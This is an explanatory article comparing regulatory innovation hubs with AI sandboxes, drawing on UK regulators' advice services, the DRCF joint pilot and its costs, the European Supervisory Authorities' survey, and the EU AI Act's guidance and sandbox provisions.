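# Regulatory innovation hubs as a lighter alternative to AI sandboxes

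## What an innovation hub is and how it differs from a sandbox

A regulatory innovation hub is a contact point at a regulator where a firm with a new product can ask how the law applies to it. Staff give informal guidance on how the rules apply to the case the firm describes. This guidance binds neither the regulator nor the courts. Financial regulators opened hubs in the 2010s, as start-ups began to sell payment apps and automated investment advice that did not fit neatly into existing licensing rules. Data protection authorities later set up similar services. Regulators now get similar questions about artificial intelligence, where one product can fall under several laws and several regulators.

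Hubs are less well known than regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, selected firms test a product for a limited time under a plan that a regulator agrees to and monitors, sometimes with relief from particular rules or penalties. The EU's AI Act provides for AI sandboxes in every member state, so discussions of how to help AI firms with the law tend to start with sandboxes. But a sandbox occupies specialist staff for months, and many firms have a question that a regulator could answer in a conversation.

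### A question about a licence

The European Supervisory Authorities' (ESAs') *Update on the functioning of innovation facilitators* (2023) gives the clearest definitions of hubs and sandboxes. The ESAs are the three EU bodies for banking, securities, and insurance and pensions. They call hubs and sandboxes collectively "innovation facilitators".

An innovation hub is a dedicated point of contact where firms can put questions to competent authorities, the national bodies that supervise and enforce the law. The hub gives non-binding guidance on whether an innovative financial product, service or business model meets licensing requirements or the supervisor's expectations. A sandbox lets firms test such a product, service or model under a specific testing plan, which a dedicated function of the authority agrees and monitors. Both definitions come from finance, but they work just as well with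 "AI system" in place of "financial product".

Suppose a start-up has built a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants from their rent payments and bank transactions, and the founders do not know whether they need a licence to sell it. A hub can tell them which of their activities the law regulates and which permission they would have to apply for. It can answer these legal questions from a description of the business, without anyone running the model. Finexos, a British firm with an AI credit-scoring engine, was in roughly this position. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reports in a review of ten years of its innovation services that it gave Finexos an "informal steer" on whether its activities were regulated and what permissions it needed.

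Now suppose the founders want to know whether borrowers understand the score, or whether lenders who use it approve more people who can repay. Officials cannot work that out from a description. It takes a trial with real applicants, a cap on their number and a plan for what happens if the model goes wrong, which is what a sandbox is for. The start-up would still need an answer to its licence question, because the FCA tells firms on its *Regulatory Sandbox* page that they must have the right authorisation before they carry out a regulated activity in a test. The FCA also says it will restrict that authorisation to the agreed test.

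The answer gives the start-up less certainty than a ruling would. The FCA says that firms follow an informal steer at their own risk, that its senior management may never have considered the steer, and that it reserves the right to change its mind. The start-up gets a well-informed prediction of how the regulator will see its business, but no protection if the prediction is wrong.

The table compares innovation hubs and sandboxes using the survey behind the ESAs' report. The survey covered 31 of the 41 financial hubs and 12 of the 14 financial sandboxes in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

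| | Innovation hub | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Start-ups and licensed firms alike; some hubs take almost any innovator, others set entry criteria | Firms that pass a selection, chiefly on readiness to test, novelty and benefit to consumers; some schemes take unlicensed firms only with a licensed partner |
| What the firm receives | Answers on licensing and other rules, sometimes a meeting with specialists | An agreed testing plan, guidance during the test and an evaluation at the end |
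| Is anything tested? | No | Yes, in most schemes with real customers and within agreed limits |
| Legal effect | None: the guidance is non-binding | Binding EU law still applies; some schemes relax national rules or grant a temporary licence |
| Duration | Usually a few days to three weeks for a reply | Most often three to five months of testing, though tests of a year or more are common; applications alone take from two weeks to nine months |
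| Demands on staff | Small for most enquiries but uneven, with specialists from other departments on call | Heavy: staff with the right expertise, regular meetings, monitoring and reports |

Applying to a hub can take as long as applying to a sandbox. The FCA's current hub service is called Innovation Pathways. The FCA's *Apply to Innovation Pathways* and *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* pages give the same timetable, with two to three weeks for a first check and then eight to twelve weeks for a panel to decide. By the end of 2023, the FCA had accepted 735 of 2,000 applications for guidance and 172 of 629 for the sandbox. It therefore helped about four times as many firms through guidance as through the sandbox, but still turned away nearly two in three applicants for guidance.

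The work a firm saves by using a hub instead of a sandbox comes after entry. A firm in Innovation Pathways gets about six months of support and then leaves. A sandbox firm has to prepare its test, obtain a restricted authorisation if its activity needs one, run the test for about six months, write a final report and apply to have the restrictions lifted.

### Sandboxes do not switch off the law

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tells applicants that its sandbox is "not regulatory exempt", but people often describe sandboxes as places where the rules do not apply. For example, Melanie Girod writes in an article on AI sandboxes for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, that start-ups in the same sandbox "are exempt from onerous banking and other regulations".

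The FCA's sandbox now offers narrower relief than its first announcement suggested. In 2015, in *Financial Conduct Authority's Project Innovate celebrates first anniversary*, the regulator promised tests "without incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". The FCA may waive or modify one of its own rules for a test, but it cannot waive national or international law. If neither guidance nor a waiver will do, it can write a letter promising not to take enforcement action over certain breaches while the firm keeps to agreed conditions. This form of enforcement relief ends with the test, covers only the FCA's own disciplinary action and does not change the firm's liability to its customers.

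In the EU, the ESAs' definition of a sandbox allows supervisors to use whatever discretion the law already gives them, but not to disapply requirements that follow from EU law. Practice varies considerably within that limit. One country's sandbox act does not class tests as professional financial services, so the legislation specific to those services does not apply to them, but the rules on money laundering and data protection do. In a few countries, the authority can be flexible only about some national rules. The survey found only one authority that refrained from enforcement, and another that considers its sandbox to involve no waivers.

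Sandboxes most often give firms individual guidance, much as hubs do, and only occasionally grant regulatory relief. The consistent difference is that sandboxes supervise testing under an agreed plan, so a firm with nothing to test gains little from a sandbox that it could not get from a hub.

This confusion has caused problems for regulators. The ESAs mention one country that gave up its sandbox and kept only its hub, because the word "sandbox" had raised market expectations that the authority could not meet. Another authority permanently suspended its sandbox after two years, partly because EU rules gave no clear basis for treating firms differently when they wanted to test something. Anyone planning a sandbox to offer relief should first find the statute that allows it, since calling a scheme a sandbox does not create that power.

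### How the two tools spread

The hub came before the sandbox. Martin Wheatley, then chief executive of the FCA, started a programme called Project Innovate on 29 May 2014, and its Innovation Hub opened on 28 October, according to the timeline in the FCA's *The journey so far and next steps*. Those five months, which included a public consultation, are a useful benchmark for anyone asked to set up a similar service.

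The sandbox followed in 2016, after the Treasury asked the FCA to study whether one was feasible. The FCA treated the hub and the sandbox as different kinds of work from the start. *Regulation and Innovation* (Ferguson, 2016), a set of slides by an FCA head of department, listed one-to-one advice through the hub under direct engagement with businesses and the sandbox under improvements to process and policy. By October 2024, more than 95 other regulators had introduced a sandbox, according to the anniversary speech *Ten years of FCA innovation* (Rusu, 2024).

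Hubs spread further than sandboxes in Europe. When the ESAs published their first joint report in January 2019, 21 EU member states and three other countries in the European Economic Area had hubs, while five member states had working sandboxes, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish joint report on regulatory sandboxes and innovation hubs* (2019). By October 2023 the ESAs counted 41 hubs, with at least one in each of the area's 30 countries, and 14 sandboxes in 12 countries. The list on the EBA's *Cross sectoral work* page shows that France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden each had a financial hub but no financial sandbox.

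These totals need some care because a few of the 41 hubs do little more than publish a contact address for enquiries. Most hubs receive up to 50 enquiries a year, and some receive fewer than ten, but one receives between 500 and 1,000. The number of firms approaching hubs rose at a majority of them between 2018 and 2022, while sandbox applications fell at a third of the authorities that run sandboxes.

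Other regulators then adopted both tools. Norway's data protection authority opened an AI sandbox in 2020, and its British counterpart, the Information Commissioner's Office, runs an advice service for innovators. In April 2024 the UK's competition, communications, data protection and financial regulators began a joint pilot to advise on AI and digital products. The four work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) describes the pilot.

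### What the Financial Conduct Authority offers AI firms in 2026

The FCA has had more time than most regulators to sort AI firms by what they need. Its free Innovation Pathways service handles questions about rules. According to the FCA's *Innovation Pathways* page, a firm gets a case manager, access to specialists and, if it needs a licence, a meeting about how to apply. The firm can have little more than an idea, provided it has researched the rules a little. The credit-scoring start-up would fit well because the FCA's *Innovation Pathways eligibility criteria* list real doubt about whether a firm needs authorisation as a good reason to apply.

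Firms still building their product can apply to the Supercharged Sandbox, which provides computing power, AI tools and synthetic data. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page lists 199 applications for 21 places in the second round, which runs from 13 July to 31 December 2026. Nvidia, the data platform NayaOne and Anthropic supply the technology. The programme is closer to a laboratory than to a regulatory sandbox in the ESAs' sense, because firms experiment in a closed cloud environment rather than on the market. Taking part does not imply approval of the product.

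AI Live Testing is for firms ready to use a system in real conditions. The FCA (2026) chose eight firms for the second group, including Barclays, UBS and the credit reference agency Experian. The planned uses include credit score insights for consumers. Advai, which specialises in testing AI systems, provides technical support. Testing began in April and should finish by the end of the year, with an evaluation due in the first quarter of 2027. The FCA also encourages AI firms to apply to its ordinary Regulatory Sandbox.

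The FCA reports that, of more than 370 applications involving algorithms or AI up to the end of 2023, 86% were for guidance through Innovation Pathways and 14% were for the sandbox. Demand across all technologies has since moved towards testing. In the year to March 2026, the sandbox received 142 applications and Innovation Pathways 113, the first time the sandbox had received more, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*. The regulator suggests that the market may be maturing, with more firms ready for live tests. Sandbox places have not kept pace with demand. The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) lists 14 acceptances for that year, though some applications may still have been pending at the cut-off date.

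### Other things called hubs

"Innovation hub" has several meanings, and regulators use the term inconsistently. The FCA, the British regulator, uses it on its *Innovation Hub* page for its sandbox and its guidance service together. The Bank of Italy's Milano Hub supports the development of projects before they go live. The Italian service most like a hub in the ordinary regulatory sense is the Fintech Channel, which takes general questions from firms at any stage. The ESAs list both as hubs. Outside regulation, the term covers technology centres, networking schemes and places that fund start-ups or help them find investors. The EU's European Digital Innovation Hubs, for example, help companies try out and adopt new technology.

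This matters in debates about AI policy. Girod reports for CEPA that critics of the AI Act's sandboxes think Europe would do better to fund "innovation hubs and innovation accelerators", because they believe sandboxes concentrate on regulatory learning at the expense of technical breakthroughs. A regulator's help desk deals only with regulation, so it would not satisfy these critics, and their argument does not support the kind of hub described here. Readers of any proposal for a "hub" can check whether its staff work for the authority that enforces the rules and whether a firm can ask them about its own product.

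## How a hub handles an enquiry

Suppose the credit-scoring start-up buys part of its model from a supplier that wants to keep the loan applicants' data to improve its own products. The founders now have a data protection question as well as a licensing one. They can take the data protection question to the advice service of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. For a year from April 2024, they could also have sent both questions in one enquiry to the AI and Digital Hub, a joint pilot that the DRCF (2024) launched so that firms would not have to approach its four regulators one by one.

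The ICO aims to answer within three weeks, while the pilot took three to six months. The pilot took longer partly because its questions were harder and partly because several regulators had to agree on one answer.

### Who may ask

According to the ICO's *Innovation advice service* page, organisations of any size and in any sector can ask for advice if they plan to use the personal data of people in the UK for something new that is not yet live. On the online form, they also have to say whether they have a problem that published guidance does not clearly resolve, so they have to read the guidance first.

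The pilot was harder to get into. The DRCF's *AI and Digital Hub* page listed four conditions: the product had to be innovative, use AI or digital technology, benefit consumers, businesses or the economy, and raise a question for at least two of the four regulators. The DRCF could also refuse an enquiry because it lacked capacity, because of the results of its background checks, or because a regulator was already investigating the product. If a question concerned only one regulator, staff gave the firm a contact at that regulator.

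Strict conditions save staff time but make applying harder. A founder who does not know the law will struggle to tell whether a question falls under two regulators. Ten of the pilot's 30 applicants got no advice because they did not meet the criteria, gave too little information or stopped replying.

Financial hubs with looser entry rules have the opposite problem. The ESAs found that some hubs get many enquiries from firms that have no clear business model yet, or that ask general questions without checking what is already public. Authorities also said that enquiries involving no innovation, and half-completed forms that don't make clear what the firm does, are among the main things that drive up costs.

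One authority concluded that helping a particular firm had not been worth the effort. The firm wanted to set up a secondary market under the EU's pilot regime for trading on distributed ledgers (shared databases of the blockchain type), and it persisted even though it had none of the legal, technical or financial resources required. Staff held many meetings to explain the requirements, while the firm seemed to expect them to act as its personal lawyers. A hub needs a way to close such cases. The ICO's terms, for example, let either side end the arrangement immediately by written notice.

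### Sharpening the question

The ICO only accepts questions about a specific aspect of a project. One of its example questions closely resembles the start-up's. In it, a business wants to use a supplier's deep learning system, and the supplier may use the customers' data to improve its model. The business asks whether such suppliers are "processors or controllers". A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor acts on a controller's instructions, so the answer determines which duties each company has.

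If a business planning an AI-led service for its customers asked what it had to do to comply with the law, the ICO would reject the enquiry. To answer, staff would have to find out what the service does, work out every rule that might apply and write what amounts to a full legal opinion.

The ICO contacts the firm within three working days of receiving a question to check that it has understood the question. It then aims to answer within 10 to 15 working days of the firm's reply. The check takes very little effort and stops staff from spending up to three weeks on a question they have misunderstood.

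The pilot's staff found that many firms needed more help than this. The DRCF's report on the pilot, *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), says that some applicants did not know the rules well enough to know what to ask, and that others struggled to frame a question across several regulators. Staff began talking to applicants earlier and published a sample question and answer. *Regulation isn't a roadblock* (Jones, 2025) quotes a participant who valued the pilot because it "extended my questions into areas I didn't know I needed to ask about".

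Under a rule like the ICO's, a hub would turn that participant away, or at least leave the unasked questions unanswered. The rule suits a small hub team and firms that already have some legal help. A hub for first-time founders should expect to talk with them before it has a question it can use. Some financial hubs prepare for this by asking for documents in advance, including the firm's own first legal analysis. They also send template replies to general enquiries so that experts see only the rest.

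### Finding people to answer it

A single regulator with one body of law can usually handle an enquiry internally. In the pilot, policy and legal specialists from all four regulators formed a project group, and one regulator led each response. Directors from each regulator met every fortnight to settle disputes.

Hubs are difficult to staff because demand is uneven. Most financial hubs in Europe get at most about one enquiry a week, which hardly justifies a full-time team, but enquiries surge when a new technology catches on. At some hubs, interest grew sharply in the first few years and then levelled off. Some authorities told the ESAs that they had no in-house experts on subjects such as cloud computing or crypto-assets. Others had trouble with questions that belonged to another authority, such as the tax office, especially where the two had no established way to pass enquiries on.

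Half of the hubs set deadlines for replies and monitor them. One authority allows 14 days for a trivial question, 28 for a difficult one and 90 for a very complex one. The pilot had a single target of eight weeks for all enquiries. Its evaluators later recommended that it sort enquiries by topic and separate simple ones from complex ones, which would bring it close to that authority's three-tier system.

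### Drafting and sign-off

The pilot's eight-week target ran from the date the regulators formally accepted a question, so it excluded the time they spent deciding whether to accept it. Even so, they missed the target for every accepted application. The fastest took 93 days (about 13 weeks) and the slowest took 169 days (about 24 weeks).

The DRCF gives several reasons. Regulators were still writing some of the policy that the answers depended on, meetings with firms were hard to schedule, and questions needed more work. Every regulator involved also had to approve the draft, and each had its own sign-off procedure and view of how much risk to take in informal advice. Colleagues gradually became more willing to show each other early drafts, which revealed disagreements sooner.

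A joint service could respond faster by skipping the common sign-off and sending the firm a separate answer from each regulator. But the firm would then have to reconcile those answers, which it came to a joint service to avoid. The pilot gave each accepted applicant a response with input from all the relevant regulators, but the DRCF concedes that fully cohesive answers were still a goal.

Authorities told the ESAs that an early unofficial view of a very complex business model could be dangerous, so they wait until their experts understand the model before giving one. Where the law has a gap, they may be able to give only a general overview. Firms tend to complain that hubs are slow and will not commit themselves. Most authorities rate their own hubs well, though few measure their performance. Two gave a negative assessment, and both cited slow replies due to a lack of staff or an inability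 to deal with enquiries properly.

### What the firm gets, and on what terms

The ICO answers the deep learning question on its *Previously asked questions* page. A supplier that acts on the business's instructions is a processor. If it uses the data for its own purposes, for example to build another model, it becomes a controller or joint controller for that use. The ICO then gives next steps, such as setting out each side's role in the contract, telling people how the business will use their data and considering whether to remove identifying details before sharing the data.

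The start-up would learn from this that the supplier cannot treat retraining as part of its service to the start-up. It would still have to find out what the supplier does with the data, because the ICO relies on the facts the start-up gives it.

The ICO's *Innovation Advice* terms deserve a close reading before anyone fills in the form:

- **Enforcement.** The ICO gives its advice without prejudice to any later decision, including enforcement action. It can change its position when it gets new information or when the law, the case law or its own policy changes.
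- **Internal sharing.** The ICO may share information about the project internally where its regulatory functions make this necessary and proportionate. Nothing in the terms keeps that information from enforcement staff.
- **Publicity.** The firm may not state or imply that the ICO has approved the product or accepted that it complies with the law.
- **Passing the advice on.** The firm may show the advice to its staff and advisers under a duty of confidence, but needs written permission to show it to anyone else.
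- **No right to an answer.** The ICO does not have to reply at all, and it accepts no liability for how long a reply takes.
- **Confidentiality.** The firm has to mark what is confidential and explain why. The ICO is subject to freedom of information law, so it may have to disclose some of what it holds.

The pilot's terms were similar. The DRCF said that its advice did not limit any regulator's later action, and told applicants that it could forward problems to the relevant department of a regulator. A firm that describes a breach to a hub has therefore reported itself, without the protection from fines that the AI Act gives sandbox participants who follow the agreed plan. Financial firms in a legal grey area run a related risk, because a hub may tell them that they have to change a business they already run.

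The ban on publicity responds to a common problem. The ESAs heard of firms that claimed regulators' support on their websites because they had taken part in a hub. Some technology suppliers that need no licence approach hubs mainly for a "stamp of approval" to show customers. Hubs cannot give this approval, and it is kinder to tell firms so on the application form than after weeks of work.

One participant told the DRCF that the pilot's advice had sped up its investment process. Under the pilot's terms, however, firms needed the regulators' agreement to show the advice to investors or anyone else except their lawyers and auditors. A hub that wants its advice to help firms raise money could prepare a short summary for investors, with the disclaimers attached.

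### Publishing the answer

Publishing an answer given to one firm can save others from asking the same question. The ICO promises to publish an anonymised version of every question and answer, set out as context, answer and next steps. The pilot published a separate case study after consulting the firm. The firm could ask for anonymity and had five working days from receiving the advice to mark what was confidential. The pilot produced eight case studies from nine full responses.

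Financial hubs provide some evidence that publishing guidance reduces enquiries. Enquiries about payment services fell in 2021 and 2022, which the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) attribute partly to authorities' guidance, such as lists of frequently asked questions. Nearly 40% of authorities keep such lists up to date, while about a fifth of hubs keep their reports entirely internal.

The usual problem with published answers is that nobody keeps them up to date. The latest update on the ICO's question page is dated 11 April 2024, and a notice on the page says its contents are under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. A firm that relies on an old answer may therefore be following outdated law. Hubs should date each answer and assign someone to withdraw it when the rules change.

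### How many firms the ICO helps

The ICO engaged with 83 organisations in 2024/25 and gave direct support to 31 of them, up from 49 and 28 in 2023/24, according to its *Creating up to £233 million of economic value for businesses* (2026). Most of the growth was in lighter contact, as the number of organisations it engaged with but did not directly support rose from 21 to 52.

These figures cover the ICO's four innovation services together, so they do not show how many questions the advice service answered. The other three are a sandbox, a team that advises organisations when they cannot reduce a project's high risks to people's data, and a service called the Innovation Hub.

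A firm would send the deep learning question to the ICO's advice service, which takes questions directly from any eligible organisation. That makes the service the ICO's innovation hub in the ordinary regulatory sense. The ICO's Innovation Hub, despite its name, works through programmes that other bodies host, such as the FCA's TechSprints (short events at which teams build prototypes) and a government-backed challenge on fairness in AI. Its staff mentor the participants, in a single session or throughout the programme.

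### What the joint pilot cost

The DRCF published a breakdown of the pilot's costs, which is rare and useful for budgeting. The pilot gave full responses to nine organisations and partial help to another 11. The last column divides each cost by these 20 organisations.

| | Cost | Per organisation helped |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, April 2024 to March 2025 | £803,498 | £40,175 |
| Marketing, video, evaluation, website, events and travel | £209,741 | £10,487 |
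| Set-up, November 2023 to March 2024 | £256,009 | £12,800 |
| Total | £1,269,248 | £63,462 |

That comes to about £63,000 per organisation, or £51,000 without the set-up phase. The total is well below the nearly £2 million in government funding that Computer Weekly reported at the launch.

These averages count a partial answer the same as a full one. They include the evaluation and a marketing campaign, neither of which answered any questions, as well as the work on ten unsuccessful applications. They leave out any benefit to firms that read the eight case studies, and what the regulators learned about working together.

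Even so, staff alone cost about £40,000 per organisation, so the pilot would have been expensive even without marketing. Much of that money paid for a four-regulator structure that would have cost nearly as much with fewer applicants and might have been able to serve more. The weak point was demand, with only 30 applications in the whole year, although the marketing campaign brought 3.1 million LinkedIn impressions and a 197% rise in web searches for the hub. A regulator working alone should not assume that an answer will cost £63,000, because it doesn't need the joint board or joint sign-off.

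### From individual answers to themes

The DRCF commissioned the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, a consultancy, to evaluate the pilot. The evaluators drew on interviews, documents and feedback from those involved. Participants reported that they understood the rules better, had saved time and money and felt more confident about their decisions. One had made the UK a priority market after receiving advice. These reports are encouraging, but they come from a few firms that used a free service and do not show what the firms would have done without it.

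The evaluators recommended that the hub continue on a modestly larger scale. They wanted it to sort enquiries, simplify the application process, give firms tools to help them write their questions, adopt a plain-language style guide and make the eight-week target more flexible. A more flexible target would be easier to meet, but firms would not get their answers any sooner. The evaluators thought that improving the existing hub and adding new services such as "regulatory sprints" would offer the best value.

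In October 2025 the DRCF moved on to a Thematic Innovation Hub, with AI agents (systems that can decide and act without a person prompting each step) as its first theme. The DRCF promised "tailored engagement and regulatory advice on priority topics", and said in its report on the pilot that informal advice would continue alongside webinars and sprints.

The first results look more like a consultation. The DRCF (2026) describes a call for input, a webinar, policy sessions and two roundtables, followed by eight general takeaways. One is that an agent's authority should expire when its task is done, so that an agent looking for a mortgage stops once the customer has one. Many of these takeaways repeat what firms told the regulators and are not a regulator's view of how the law applies to a particular product. The DRCF reports no answers to individual firms. *Objective 2*, a chapter of the ICO's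 2025/26 annual report, calls the thematic hub the next phase of joint innovation services and does not mention individual enquiries.

Discussions like these can reach more firms for less money, and they help regulators decide what guidance to write. But they replace only part of what the pilot did, and the evaluators had recommended adding to the enquiry service rather than dropping it. Firms at the sessions said that small companies and start-ups needed clearer guidance on data protection. Unless the DRCF starts taking individual questions again, the credit-scoring start-up will have to ask the FCA about its licence and the ICO about its supplier, and work out for itself how the two answers fit together.

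## Getting guidance under the EU AI Act

The UK's joint enquiry service was a voluntary pilot, so the four regulators were free to replace it with webinars and roundtables. EU member states have less freedom because the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires each of them to give smaller firms a channel for asking how the Act applies.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the Act's duties for many high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. The Act sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as tools for recruitment and credit scoring, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. Lawmakers postponed these duties because technical standards were late and some countries had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. Firms have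 16 more months to seek guidance, but in some countries they may have to wait for an authority that can provide it.

### What Article 62 promises smaller firms

Most of the support in Article 62 is for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including start-ups. The table summarises the European Commission's *Article 62* page. A provider develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses one. The AI Office, part of the Commission, helps to apply the Act and supervises some systems itself.

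| Duty | Who owes it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Use existing channels, or create new ones, to give advice and answer queries about the Act | Member states | SMEs, deployers, other innovators and, as appropriate, local public authorities |
| Organise training and awareness activities | Member states | SMEs, deployers and, as appropriate, local public authorities |
| Give priority access to AI sandboxes | Member states | SMEs with a registered office or branch in the EU that meet the entry criteria |
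| Help firms take part in writing technical standards | Member states | SMEs and other stakeholders |
| Reduce fees for conformity assessments in line with a firm's size and market | Whoever sets the fees | SMEs that are providers |
| Maintain a single information platform | AI Office | All operators in the EU |
| Provide templates, run information campaigns and promote good practice in public procurement | AI Office | No particular group |

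The duty to answer queries effectively creates an innovation hub, although the Act doesn't call it one. Article 57, which mainly concerns sandboxes, also requires the Commission to build an online interface where firms can find sandboxes and put enquiries to national authorities. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, firms can also use it to seek "non-binding guidance on the conformity of innovative products, services, business models" that use AI. This is close to the ESAs' definition of a hub. The provision refers to the query channels in Article 62, so a firm should be able to ask for guidance through those channels without applying to a sandbox.

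Article 62 leaves the quality of the service to each country. It sets no deadline for replies and does not require authorities to publish their answers. A government could arguably comply with little more than an email address and someone to read the messages, which is all a few financial hubs offer.

The fee reduction will not help every small provider. A conformity assessment is the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Under Article 43, providers of recruitment and credit-scoring tools carry out this check themselves, so they have no outside assessor to pay.

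The 2026 regulation extended several benefits to small mid-caps, the next size of company up from SMEs. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives the limits as fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Steptoe and another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), list preferential access to sandboxes among the benefits, but the regulation gives small mid-caps this priority only in a sandbox run by the AI Office. It did not amend Article 62, so the duty to give priority in national sandboxes still covers only SMEs. Small mid-caps can still use the query channels, because these are also open to "other innovators".

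### What authorities may advise on

Article 70 allows but does not require national authorities to offer guidance and advice on implementing the Act, particularly to SMEs and small mid-caps. Together, the two articles require each country to have a channel for queries, but they give a firm no clear right to an answer about its own product. Authorities should take account of any guidance from the Commission and from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate their work.

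Many questions about AI also involve other laws. If an authority wants to advise on a system in an area that other EU law covers, Article 70 requires it to consult the authorities responsible for that law, "as appropriate". A question about training a model on job applications should therefore reach the data protection authority. The firm does not have to find each regulator itself, but the Act does not require the authorities to give a joint answer like those from the UK's pilot.

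### The Commission's Service Desk

The AI Office met its duty to provide a platform in October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025) describes three tools:

- a compliance checker, which helps firms find out whether they have duties under the Act and what steps to take
- an explorer for browsing the Act's articles, annexes and recitals
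- a form for sending questions to the AI Act Service Desk, a team of experts who work closely with the AI Office

The platform opened in English, French and German, and the Commission planned to add the EU's other official languages in early 2026.

The checker is useful for a first look, but its result depends on the quality of the description the firm enters. *Get your AI Act together*, a guide by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that the checker comes with "disclaimers aplenty". A firm with an unusual product will get more help from the question form, where it can explain the details.

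Neither Article 62 nor the launch announcement gives the Service Desk's answers any legal force, so firms should treat them as informal guidance. A written answer protects a firm much less than a promise not to fine it would, but it could still help if the firm later turns out to have broken the rules, because Article 99 requires authorities to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they set a fine.

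A more basic limitation is that national authorities, not the AI Office, supervise most AI systems. The AI Office has exclusive responsibility mainly for systems built on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, by the same company or group that developed the model, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. There are exceptions, including some systems in financial services and law enforcement. A start-up that builds on someone else's model will usually answer to a national authority, so the Service Desk can tell it how a central team of experts reads the law, but not how its own supervisor will act.

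It is hard to say how well the desk works, because the Commission does not appear to have published how many questions the desk receives or how quickly it replies, and no independent test of its answers seems to be public.

Guidance on the platform can go out of date, as the ICO's published answers can. In April 2026, the European Commission's list of frequently asked questions gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment. That was correct at the time, but the amendments changed the date before the duties took effect.

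Several documents that firms will need are still to come. The amended Act requires the Commission to produce a simplified technical documentation form for SMEs and small mid-caps, and guidelines on simpler quality management for SMEs. Guidance on monitoring a system after its launch, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027. The duties for recruitment tools start three months later, so firms should begin planning before the template arrives.

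### National desks and European Digital Innovation Hubs

Some countries opened AI service desks before most of the Act applied. Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, RTR, has run one since 2024 as an information and contact point. Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, opened its own in 2025, with an online tool that helps companies work out whether the Act covers them. The German agency is also preparing for sandboxes. Its *AI regulatory sandboxes* lists a pilot sandbox simulation and participation in EUSAiR, a pilot project for AI sandboxes.

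A national desk can be more useful than the Commission's if the authority that runs it will also supervise the firm. Sometimes a different authority runs the desk. For many AI systems that banks and other regulated financial institutions use, the financial supervisor enforces the Act. If a bank asks a telecoms regulator about its credit-scoring model, it may get a sensible answer, but that regulator won't be the one inspecting the model. A firm should therefore first ask a national desk which authority supervises its product.

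European Digital Innovation Hubs are usually EU-funded partnerships of universities, research institutes and business organisations. They train staff, help firms look for finance and let companies try out technology. Under Article 58, authorities should direct sandbox participants to these hubs, among other services, where relevant. A start-up could go to one for help with testing a model or preparing its documents. But the hubs are not regulators, so their view of the law has no more official standing than a consultant's.

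### What only a sandbox gives

The plan for an AI sandbox project sets out its aims, conditions, timetable and methods. The plan can include tests in real-world conditions, which no longer need a separate plan since the amendments. The authority guides the firm during the project and can suspend a test if the firm cannot adequately reduce a significant risk. SMEs can take part free of charge.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did, the results and the lessons. The firm can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully, and can use both documents to help show that it complies with the Act. Regulators and outside assessors must take them "positively into account" to speed up assessments, but neither document certifies the system. The public sees the exit report only if both the firm and the authority explicitly agree.

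The Act also protects a firm from administrative fines for breaching it if the firm keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the system and gave guidance on complying with it. Firms should therefore ask which authorities will take part before they sign the plan. The firm remains liable for any damage the experiment causes to other people, and authorities can still order corrections.

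Article 59 gives some participants another advantage, the right to reuse personal data that someone lawfully collected for a different purpose. The right is narrow. According to the European Commission's *Article 59* page, the system must serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas:

- public safety and health
- the environment and climate
- energy sustainability
- transport and critical infrastructure
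- public administration and services

The firm must also show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. It has to keep the data in an isolated environment, delete them afterwards and ensure the processing leads to no decisions about the people concerned. Most commercial products will fall outside the five areas and need an ordinary legal basis under data protection law.

### When the sandboxes will open

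Each member state must have at least one national AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year after the original deadline. It can share one with other countries. The date was something of a compromise, as the Council, which represents national governments, had wanted 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Under the Council's plan, a country could have opened its sandbox on the same day that recruitment tools became subject to the high-risk duties.

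The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox, but only for the systems it supervises. The Commission had spoken of starting in 2028, but the final regulation gives no date and does not require the AI Office to set one up. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, may run another sandbox for those institutions.

National sandboxes also need common rules on who can join, how to apply and how a project ends. The Commission must set these in an implementing act, a more detailed law made under the AI Act. It collected feedback on a draft until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes* notice. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* reports that the draft made participation free for SMEs and let authorities recover costs from larger companies. The EDPS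 (2026) sent formal comments in March. In April, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reported that the Commission had not yet adopted the implementing act.

The July amendments then required the implementing act to also include rules on governance, such as how data protection authorities take part in supervision. A regulator planning a sandbox should check for the adopted text before setting its entry criteria, and can meanwhile prepare the parts the Act already settles, such as the exit report.

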